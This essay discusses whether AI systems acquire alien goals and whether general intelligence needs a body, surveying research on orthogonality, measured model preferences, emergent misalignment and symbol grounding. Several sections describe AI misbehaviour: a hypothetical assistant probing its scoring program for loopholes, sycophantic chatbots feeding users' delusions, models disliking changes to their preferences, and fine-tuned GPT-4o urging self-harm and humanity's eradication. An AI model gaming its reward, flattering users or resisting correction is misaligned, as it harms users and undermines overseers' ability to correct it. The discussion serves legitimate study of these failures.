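Even if most possible minds have alien goals, it follows that an artificial mind will probably have them only if AI developers pick minds at random. Nearly all of the roughly 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible strings of 20 letters are gibberish, yet you can read a newspaper without finding any gibberish because journalists don't choose letters at random. It is also unclear how to count goals, since wanting everyone to flourish could be one goal or eight billion.

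Machine learning shows how badly such a count can mislead. Suppose engineers train a program on 10,000 photos to recognise cats. Of the rules that fit those photos, far more fail on new photos than work on them. If every rule that fitted the training photos were equally likely, the program would almost certainly be useless on new ones. Such programs often work well because training makes some rules more likely than others.

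Someone who expects alien goals can reply by counting only the goals that would lead to the behaviour training rewards, rather than all possible minds. If there are several, developers need some reason to think training will favour the one they intended.

### One behaviour, several goals

Suppose a pharmacy chain trains an assistant to answer customers' questions, and raters score its answers. The chain wants the assistant to care about customers' health. The table compares this goal with two others the assistant might acquire.

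| Situation | Goal: customers' health | Goal: customers' approval | Goal: a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a routine question, and the rater knows the answer | answers correctly | answers correctly | answers correctly |
| A customer is sure that a useless remedy works | disagrees politely | agrees | does whatever the rater prefers |
| The assistant finds the program that calculates its score | leaves it alone | leaves it alone | looks for loopholes |

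If the assistant faces only routine questions in training, all three goals earn the same score. Which goal it learns would then depend on something else, such as which is easiest for the network to learn. The pharmacies can add customers with false beliefs to the training and reward polite disagreement, which makes a pure desire for approval less likely. But this works only where the raters know better than the customer, and it doesn't distinguish concern for health from a desire for high scores.

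Real systems have shown behaviour like that in the lower rows. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen observes that selecting AI systems for usefulness tends to make them sycophantic, and that chatbots have encouraged some users in delusions and even suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares cite psychosis involving chatbots as a case where a system understands something without caring about it. Both explanations could be true, since a model could know what is good for a user while training has mostly taught it to please. The model may also have failed to notice that the user was ill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the AI agents in a July 2026 hacking incident seemed mainly to want to understand how they were scored.

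### Evolution as a precedent

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex, friendship and good stories, not people whose final goal is to leave as many descendants as possible. Many people use contraception, and a biologist may do so while understanding exactly why sex feels good. If training works similarly, an AI could understand what its developers were rewarding and still want something else. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Orthogonality*, writing that the only preferences training makes especially easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones".

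Heylighen contrasts animals, which compete with each other, with AI systems, which people select for usefulness. This is a good reason not to expect a machine to want power for the same reasons a king does. But the analogy requires only a gap between what a process selects for and what the resulting creature wants, not selfishness, and Heylighen himself describes such gaps. For example, universities that reward researchers for the number of papers they publish get more papers, but many of them are redundant or incomplete.

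A better objection is that developers have far more control than evolution, which can't plan ahead. They can choose the training documents, test a model in thousands of invented situations and retrain it if they dislike the results. This makes them more likely to notice a bad goal and correct it. But the problem in the pharmacy remains, because a test still measures behaviour, and an assistant whose goal is to get high scores has a strong reason to do well on tests.

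The analogy also suggests that the gap might be fairly small. Hunger led our ancestors to eat, and love for their children led them to keep the children alive, so their desires served reproduction quite well in the conditions they evolved in. When conditions changed, contraception made the gap much larger. An AI's goals might similarly resemble the intended ones in familiar situations and differ from them in new ones. That would be less alarming than a random goal, but it matters a great deal for a general intelligence, which has to deal with new situations. We can't infer from a single precedent how often this would happen or how serious it would be.

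### What human text carries

Language models learn from the written record of human life, which evolution had nothing like, and Heylighen thinks this gives them human values along with human knowledge. Most of our values are implicit. Someone buying a washing machine weighs considerations such as price, reliability, noise, looks and effect on the environment, but she couldn't say exactly how much each one counts, so a programmer couldn't write a formula for her choice. King Midas also failed to state everything he valued when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, forgetting that he would need to eat. A model doesn't need a complete list of values, because it can learn from many examples how people weigh them.

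Heylighen considers how a model would complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is". The model picks from words that would plausibly come next, usually one such as "wrong" or "evil", and is very unlikely to continue with "a type of motor sport". Feedback from people then strengthens its tendency to give correct and morally acceptable answers.

Models pick up less admirable human habits too. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that every model tested chose a premium product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. A language model has no use for a treat, so it presumably learned this pattern from people.

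People also write propaganda, blackmail notes and novels about murderers, and a good text predictor has to predict those as well. Heylighen thinks public documents are very unlikely to contain criminal plans, but he also wants developers to install guardrails, which would hardly be necessary if training on text were enough to make models good. A model learns from text how all sorts of people think, including nurses and torturers. It could use this knowledge to manipulate people, as a con artist exploits his victim's conscience.

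However, the gap between understanding and caring may be smaller in a language model than Yudkowsky and Soares's examples suggest. They imagine a mind that wants to make tiny titanium cubes because its calculations about cubes directly control its actions. When developers train a model to write what a kind and competent person would write, its calculations about that person directly control what it writes. If they still do so in new situations, the model may be kind without needing a further goal. But this depends on what sort of person the calculations are about, which can change with the prompt or further training.

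### Does a search for answers need human values?

Heylighen has a more ambitious argument, which would make human-like values a practical requirement for intelligence. It starts from the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant in a complicated situation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

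possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer is far worse. If each word came from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10<sup>2000</sup> possible answers. No computer could examine them all and pick the one that best served its goal.

An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly all its options without looking at them. Animals do this by following their needs, and language models, according to Heylighen, rely on the sense of relevance they learned from human writing. He concludes that knowledge and values can't be separated in such a model, and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would consider suppliers and machinery, but the idea of using human flesh as raw material would never come up. Heylighen allows that it might if the model had read about Bostrom's thought experiment.

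Chess is a good test of this argument. Chess programs easily beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. They look ahead along promising lines and estimate how good the resulting positions are. A program can learn to make these estimates by playing many games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Suppose engineers take the same learning algorithm and swap the rewards for winning and losing. The second program has to learn to make its opponent checkmate it, which chess puzzle composers call a selfmate. This also takes skill if the opponent is trying to avoid giving checkmate. Without having to examine every sequence of moves, the winning program learns that its own exposed king is a danger, while the losing program learns that it is an opportunity.

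Heylighen is right that each program learns knowledge and values together. An estimate of a chess position is both a prediction of the result and a judgement of how desirable the position is. But these values come from the reward, which the engineers can reverse. *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a forum post from the time of the early language model GPT-3, says that engineers of game-playing programs normally state the problem first, and the learning algorithm then works towards that goal. The frame problem shows that an intelligent system needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but not that it has to share human values.

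Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with a clear result. The same forum post explains why the real world is harder. A program rewarded only for making paperclips would probably never learn what a dog is, since dogs have almost nothing to do with paperclips. It would also rarely get useful feedback, because most events have no obvious effect on the number of paperclips. GPT-3 acquired much broader abilities by learning to predict text, without a task-specific goal. If the first general systems also learn mainly from human text, they will probably start with a largely human sense of what is relevant.

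But once a model has learned what dogs, factories and people are, its developers can train it further with almost any reward. They are then in the same position as the engineers with the chess program and no longer need the reward to teach the model about the world.

Heylighen also argues that no agent could eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips. If it replaced wood with metal to prevent termites, the metal could rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would create another problem. This is true, but a factory manager doesn't need a complete list of obstacles either. A machine with a strange goal could use the same rough methods as the manager if they worked well enough.

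### Asking models what they prefer

Some experiments on the values of AI systems measure stated values, which a model expresses when asked, and others measure behaviour, which is what it does when given a task. Researchers can't observe a model's final goals directly and have to infer them. A waiter may smile at every customer and say he loves making people happy, but we would learn more about his final goals by watching him with a customer who never tips.

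Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) mainly measured stated values in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and presented the options in both orders, because a model might favour whichever came first.

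They then tried to explain the answers with a formula that gives every outcome a position on a single scale:

$$p_{xy} = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = m_x - m_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{v_x + v_y}$$

- $p_{xy}$ is the probability that the model chooses outcome $x$ over outcome $y$.
- $m_x$ is the average value, or utility, of outcome $x$ to the model, so $d$ is the gap between the two outcomes.
- $v_x$ measures how much that value varies from one answer to the next, and $s$ combines this variation for both outcomes.
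- $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1, using the normal distribution.

If $x$ is one point above $y$ and $v$ is 0.25 for both, the model should choose $x$ about 92% of the time. If the two outcomes have the same average value, it should choose each half the time. The formula fits well only if the answers are fairly consistent. A model that preferred tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would have no consistent ranking. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles in fewer than 1% of sets.

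Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. Reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike gaining power by force, but they also tended to dislike having their preferences changed, which could make a bad preference harder to correct.

The researchers also estimated how many lives in one country a model would treat as worth the same as one life in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same value as one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The developers presumably didn't intend this, and the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

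These findings are evidence that training can produce consistent preferences that nobody chose, but they are weaker evidence of how far those preferences are from human ones. Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' political preferences with those of politicians, but they used another language model to simulate the politicians. People's choices might also reveal that they value some nationalities more than others, even if they say they don't.

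### Preferences that don't motivate

A ranking of outcomes becomes a goal only if it affects what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences don't depend entirely on having to answer "A" or "B", but the models only had to state a choice, not act on it.

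In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models did better work when it could lead to an outcome they ranked highly. They first repeated the earlier measurements and got similarly consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of choices not used to calculate them. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model ranked highly in one version and low in the other. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing which outcome was at stake.

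The models did no better when they could win something they preferred. The table shows how often the judges chose work written under the first of two prompts, so 50% means the difference between the prompts had no effect.

| Comparison | First version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no such appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
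| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal to make an effort improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could clearly do better work. But the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't make them write better than when nothing was at stake. We expect most people would try at least a little harder in that situation.

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the measured preferences as final goals. But a preference can affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had little or no consistent effect on how well they performed tasks. In Zhou and Ackerman's own experiment, the models also did worse work when success would pay for something harmful. Training may have taught them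 to avoid helping with harm, but not to write a better essay when doing so would help giant pandas.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how they would play the final round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves. So a model that ranks its own wellbeing above a stranger's in a questionnaire may not act accordingly.

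### A little training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to get money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity.

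Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither had this effect. Since the educational examples also taught the models to write insecure code, the difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant. Secretly giving a customer dangerous code suggests malice, but showing it to students doesn't.

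One possible explanation for why harmful fine-tuning can make a model worse in general is that models learn human concepts from text. In stories and in life, people who cheat their customers often do other bad things, and a model may have learned this pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found some support for this explanation. After harmful fine-tuning, four models gave misaligned answers in 16.67% to 35% of cases. Internal features connected with manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger, while those connected with empathy and refusing requests became weaker.

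Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the explanation that the model becomes an evil character. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how similar its internal response to a new prompt was to its responses to the fine-tuning examples. The more similar they were, the worse the model behaved on that prompt after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing the format of the fine-tuning examples, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Format would probably not matter so much if the model had acquired a general goal of harming people.

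Domingues and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, with eight models and 13 sets of fine-tuning examples. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning. They calculated the change in each behaviour as

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{after}) - r_b(\text{before})}{1 - r_b(\text{before})}$$

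where $r_b$ is the share of answers that show behaviour $b$. If a model gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, $\Delta_b$ would be 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the largest possible increase. The table gives the average for five of the models, along with changes in their ability on standard tests and in the share of their answers that made sense.

| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability | Change in coherent answers |
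|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 points | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 point | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

Llama-3.3-70B kept nearly all its ability on the tests but behaved considerably worse. This counts against Heylighen's claim that knowledge and values are inseparable in language models. Models may learn the two together at first, but later training can change their behaviour without removing much of their knowledge. The separation isn't complete, since Llama also gave more incoherent answers, which the researchers excluded from the measurements of bad behaviour.

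The differences between models are also evidence against a general law that narrow training corrupts them. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, though this may be because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions, but it did increase discrimination on the larger test. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and examples only once and used language models as judges, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

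*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also made models misbehave through narrow fine-tuning, but found the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to stop the misbehaviour almost at once, though most of this quick recovery depended on the length of the answers in the examples. With lengths matched, the researchers could make the same models misbehave and recover repeatedly. We wouldn't expect this of a system protecting a firm final goal. The behaviour looks more like a set of learned habits that further examples can push towards or away from human values.

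## Does a general intelligence need a body?

In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, language models wrote no better when good work could save 1,000 lives. People who think intelligence needs a body can explain this by saying that a system without one has nothing at stake. They also think a body gives words meaning by connecting them with what they stand for, and supplies practical know-how, such as how hard to grip an egg. "Body" can mean physical hardware, sensors and motors, an environment that acts back on the system, or a living organism, and the arguments don't all require the same kind.

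### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. His example was a person trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters to look up. Someone who already spoke English might eventually make progress, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, because they would know what people tend to write about. Harnad thought the task would be impossible for someone with no first language, even with all of Chinese literature to study.

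A payroll program would work the same way if we replaced the word "salary" with "giraffe" throughout, because its rules depend only on the shapes of the symbols. Its output is about money only because we interpret it that way, just as we give meaning to the words in a book.

Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to the senses:

- **Telling things apart:** The system keeps a copy of what reaches its senses, such as the shape that a horse casts on the retina. By comparing copies, it can tell one horse from another.
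- **Naming them:** From many examples, the system learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. It can then respond to any horse with the name "horse". Harnad thought that a neural network could do this learning.
- **Combining names:** Once the system has connected "horse" and "stripes" with the right things, it can learn from a description alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

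In Harnad's proposal, basic words such as "horse" must be connected to the senses, but most words don't need a sensory connection of their own because they can be defined using other words. For example, someone who knew what horses and stripes look like could recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes", even if they had never seen one. A camera might be enough to connect "horse" to the senses. The proposal therefore requires senses, and probably movement, but not a living body.

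In a footnote, Harnad limits the symbol grounding problem to models of the mind. If a program that only manipulated symbols could do everything people wanted from AI, there would be no reason to insist that its symbols have a meaning of their own. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots and machine vision, because ungrounded programs made such strange mistakes. A program that described a scene sensibly might give the wrong answer when asked whether a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Current chatbots answer that question correctly. General intelligence concerns what a system can do, so Harnad's argument affects it only if a lack of grounding limits performance.

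### Borrowed meaning

Language models have revived the dispute, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises. The computational linguists Bender and Koller hold that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models can refer to things in the world without having a body. They distinguish several kinds of grounding, including sensorimotor grounding, which links a concept to a system's own representations of sensing and moving. Harnad relied on this kind, but they think it doesn't solve his problem.

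*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) lists three ways a speaker can be connected to the world: through the senses and movement, through reliable channels of information, and through a community whose members give one another reasons. It argues that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already done the grounding and a model can only lose some of it by making things up.

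A model's words do seem to have got their meaning from people. But people also depend on others for most of what they can talk about, and hardly anyone who discusses Antarctica has been there. A model can also sometimes discover something that nobody told it, for example by running a program that everyone believed to be correct and finding an error.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) considers the argument that language models can't think because thinking requires senses and they have none. He rejects the claim that thinking requires senses by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar being, a "floating man" who comes into existence in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart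 so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought that this man would still know that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a system, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to think it is possible unless somebody finds a hidden obstacle. He considers several possible obstacles, such as the theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience and the theory that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes. He thinks each theory is plausible for some thoughts but not for all. For example, the concept of red may well include something from vision, but the concept of two probably doesn't.

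The table gives his tentative view of what different beings could think about.

| Subject | Pure thinker | Pure thinker that also uses language | Being with senses and a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, causes, its own thinking | yes | yes | yes |
| Barack Obama, water | only by description | yes | yes |
| Red, loud, painful | partly | partly | yes |
| How to ride a bicycle | theory only | theory only | yes, with practice |

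Without language, a pure thinker could think of Obama only as whoever has certain characteristics. If it read about him, it could think about the man himself, because other speakers' use of the name goes back to him. We can think about Cleopatra for the same reason.

Chalmers claims that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think. Even if he is right, conceiving of a fully formed pure thinker doesn't tell us how one could come about. He thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. A language model has an advantage over such a person because it learns from the writing of people who could see and touch. Chalmers calls this an indirect sort of sensory grounding.

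Adding pictures seems to help less than one might expect. The text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also processed images did about equally well on exams such as those for law school. Chalmers also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, who found that models that had only read about colours and directions represented them in much the same way as models that had processed images. Pictures can still help by providing information missing from the text, but if both models had the same information, Chalmers would expect pictures to give no advantage on written tasks.

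### Knowing how

A baker can feel when to stop kneading but may be unable to explain how. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that all human intelligence depends on this kind of skill. In his view, we don't get around in the world by applying a list of facts and rules. Nobody could finish writing such a list, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies. The rule "take your shoes off at the door", for example, needs exceptions for shops and for firefighters.

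Dreyfus was criticising programs whose rules people wrote by hand, whereas neural networks learn from examples. Chalmers suggests that training on huge amounts of text may give a language model much of the background that Dreyfus thought computers lacked. He points out that brief extra training is enough to adapt a language model's representations to the task of controlling a body.

Dreyfus also objected that reality is continuous, whereas a computer's symbols are separate units. Ma and Narayanan answer this with a theorem about signals. A series of measurements captures a sound without loss if

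$$f_s > 2 f_{\max}$$

- $f_s$ is the number of measurements per second.
- $f_{\max}$ is the highest frequency in the sound.

People can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so a CD, which stores 44,100 measurements per second, can capture everything they hear. This is a good answer for sound, but it doesn't help with the baker's skill if nobody has recorded it in any form.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought early AI had put too much effort into internal descriptions of the world. In 1991 he argued that perception and action were the essential parts of intelligence, and he built walking robots that moved like insects. If a leg hits something, such a robot lifts the leg higher, so it doesn't need to plan each step on a map. This works well on rough ground because the robot can sense everything it needs to know at the time. It is less useful for planning something months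 ahead, such as a wedding, because the robot can't sense future conditions.

### What kind of body would an AGI need?

In *Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence*, Kremelberg (2019) argues that an AGI should have a body as similar as possible to a human one. The body would have to shape the system's development from the start, so adding sensors to a finished program wouldn't be enough. Kremelberg's evidence comes from neuroscience, which shows that people use some of the same brain areas to understand language as they do to sense and move. There is also a theory that abstract concepts grow out of bodily ones, which would explain why we say that prices rise and spirits sink.

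This is evidence about how humans think, and Kremelberg needs a further argument to show that it applies to all agents. For most of history, every chess player had a stomach, but playing chess doesn't require one. Even in humans, activity in the motor areas might accompany understanding without contributing to it, as foot-tapping accompanies listening to music. Kremelberg accepts that bodily experience may not be the only way to give symbols meaning, but thinks it could at least be an efficient one.

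Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that language leaves out too much. Someone who says that people can eat pork belly assumes that it has been cleaned and cooked, and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. Plans also depend on physical details. A robot planning a route through a building must consider whether it will fit under the doorways and whether the floor will hold it.

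These examples show that a general system needs a lot of physical knowledge, but not that it has to get that knowledge through its own body. For example, a dispatcher at a removal firm can plan for low doorways without leaving the office.

Tan and Jaiswal also think that most careful researchers won't accept a system as an AGI until it has controlled a robot successfully in everyday situations for a long time. The real world is unpredictable, keeps changing while a robot decides what to do, and never presents exactly the same situation twice, so passing this test would be impressive. But failing it wouldn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. People who are paralysed from the neck down can't do most everyday physical tasks, yet they have general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal also base part of their case on tasks that language models did badly in 2023, such as common-sense reasoning.

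*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein with two kittens in a carousel. One kitten could move the carousel, while the other rode along and saw the same things. Only the kitten that controlled its movement developed normal vision. Paolo and colleagues conclude that a system must interact with the world to understand it. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from fixed datasets that engineers prepare.

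But both kittens had bodies, so the experiment supports the importance of acting and seeing what happens, which a system might be able to do without an animal's body. Paolo and colleagues seem to accept this, because they count anything as embodied if it perceives an environment, acts on it and learns from it, including a router that learns to manage traffic in a telecommunications network. They consider the systems that recommend posts on social media closer to being embodied than language models, because those systems keep learning from what users click on.

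All three papers say that AGI needs embodiment, but their criteria would give different answers about whether a given system has it. Kremelberg would be unlikely to count the router as embodied. Tan and Jaiswal's definition allows a virtual environment, although the test they find most convincing requires a real robot.

### Having something to lose

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argues in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that reasoning depends on the regulation of the body. He describes patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions. One spent almost half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment, considering his other engagements and even the likely weather. When the doctors told him to come on the second date, he agreed at once.

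Damasio's explanation is that most people have learned to associate their options with bodily feelings, which he calls somatic markers. If you think about lending money to an unreliable cousin, your stomach may tighten, and you drop the idea before working out the details. These feelings draw on the same processes that keep the heartbeat, temperature and blood sugar within safe limits. Someone without these feelings can keep listing considerations without any seeming more important than the rest.

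Damasio's patients are good evidence that people need a quick way to rank their options and stop deliberating, but weaker evidence that the ranking has to come from a body. A chess program can learn to ignore unpromising moves without any feelings. Damasio also thinks that the brain can sometimes simulate a bodily response instead of waiting for the body to produce it, and if so, a simulation might be enough for a machine too.

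Paolo and colleagues want AI systems to have more at stake. They think language models make things up because they don't care about the truth, and that an agent would learn to value truth if it prioritized its own survival and its ties to people. They have a point, since a guide who has to cross a frozen lake herself will check the ice. But true beliefs don't always help an agent survive. A courtier may live longer if he believes whatever the king believes. Developers could also reward accuracy directly, without threatening the system's existence.

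Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what makes an intelligent agent act when its survival isn't at stake. They favour the theory that agents try to reduce surprise and uncertainty. Engineers already give programs a similar motive by rewarding them for exploring, and this doesn't require a living body.

### An online agent with a human helper

Ma and Narayanan, who think that intelligence requires grounding but not a body, examine five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. They argue that a system would satisfy all of them if it had four properties:

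- **Motivation:** The system must rank some states of the world as better than others, so it needs grounding.
- **Prediction:** This doesn't even need grounding, because language models can predict text very well from statistical patterns.
- **Understanding of causes:** The system must act and see what changes. It can do this in a digital environment that follows consistent rules.
- **Learning from experience:** The system must be able to tell good results from bad ones and find ways to get more of the good ones. Programs have learned to play Go better than any human in this way.

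Since a system could have all four without a body, Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't require one.

The weak point is the definition of intelligence, because a very simple program could have all four properties to a small degree. Legg and Hutter's almost trivial learner, with its table of past actions, has a goal, makes crude predictions, acts and learns from the results. So the list doesn't specify what makes an intelligence general. Ma and Narayanan also say that a digital agent doesn't need a feel for physics, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. But a system that had mastered only a digital environment might be helpless in others, and Legg and Hutter's definition requires ability in a wide range of environments.

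Their definition of embodiment as presence in physical space also makes the conclusion easier to reach. An agent that acts online and learns from the results has no body by this definition, but it would have one according to Paolo and colleagues.

Ma and Narayanan's main example is an online agent that has to earn money. A cooperative human transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past websites that block bots. The human follows only direct instructions, so every idea has to come from the agent.

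Most of this help is needed only because websites require their users to be human. A bank's rule that only people can open accounts doesn't show a limit on what a mind without a body can do. If the agent decided to sell bread, it would need a different kind of help. It could tell the helper to knead the dough until it feels smooth, but the helper would supply the skill that the instruction leaves out. Ma and Narayanan's rule about ideas allows this, because the helper's know-how isn't an idea. To find out what the agent could do by itself, we could replace the helper with a robot arm that needs an exact command for every movement.

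The example makes it plausible that a system without a body could achieve many physical goals by instructing people. Relying on other people's hands doesn't necessarily disqualify it, since architects rarely lay bricks. But the example is a thought experiment that assumes computing power costs nothing and the agent is built as well as possible. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because it is hard to create a sufficiently complex and consistent digital environment. They also concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to develop a feel for physics.

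### What a model can learn about a flower

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of a human concept a model can learn without a body. They took ratings of about 4,442 words from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, and asked four language models to rate words using matching instructions. Seven of the rating scales were general, such as how exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much people experience something through actions of the torso.

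People don't fully agree about such things, so for each rating the researchers compared a model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with each other. The table shows the number of ratings for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | General ratings (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
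| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models seem to have learned more about how people feel about flowers than about how flowers smell or how we handle them. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may not write much about movement, or that concepts of movement may depend more on bodily experience. If people write too little about movement, more data could fill the gap.

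GPT-4 makes it harder to argue that only a body could provide knowledge of touch and movement. It has no skin or arms, yet its ratings for touch and for hand and arm actions agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people agreed with each other. A model that gives something close to the average answer will usually agree with individuals better than they agree among themselves, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4 knows more about touch than we do.

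Images may account for some of GPT-4's advantage, since it learned from both images and text, while GPT-3.5 learned only from text. GPT-4 improved most on ratings closely related to vision, and how closely they were related explained about 70% of the variation in its improvement. The figure was 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM, which also learned only from text. But these models may differ in many other ways, and the companies reveal too little about their training for anyone to isolate the effect of images. All four models are old, so newer ones may have closed some of the gaps.

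Xu and colleagues also mention research showing that people with little or no sight from birth can have colour concepts similar to those of sighted people. Language can apparently make up for some missing experience, although these people still have their other senses. Ratings measure what someone knows about a concept, not what they can do with it. For example, someone can know that swimming uses the arms and legs without being able to swim.

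### Unfamiliar games and unfamiliar kitchens

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple interactive games without instructions. Players have to work out how to win by trying actions and seeing what happens. Humans can solve all the games. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the best frontier model scored only 0.50% at release.

In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Because the harness is standard, this is the score to compare with other models' scores. With a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context, Astra scored 99.9%.

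Astra has no body, so the near-zero scores in March don't show that a system needs one to find its way around a new environment. The earlier models must have been missing something else. The large difference between the harnesses suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty came from keeping track of what had happened in the game. Like the kitten that controlled the carousel, a model playing these games can act and see the result. But the games wait for the model's next move, while many events in the physical world, such as a glass falling off a table, continue whether or not it acts.

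A household robot has to be able to deal with a falling glass. Ma and Narayanan point out that Moravec's paradox still applies to AI. This is the observation that chess and mathematics are fairly easy for computers, while grasping an object takes a great deal of computing power. Robots can practise quickly and safely in simulations, but Paolo and colleagues note that a robot that does well there may fail in the real world. In a real home, it may come across objects and behaviour that its training didn't include.

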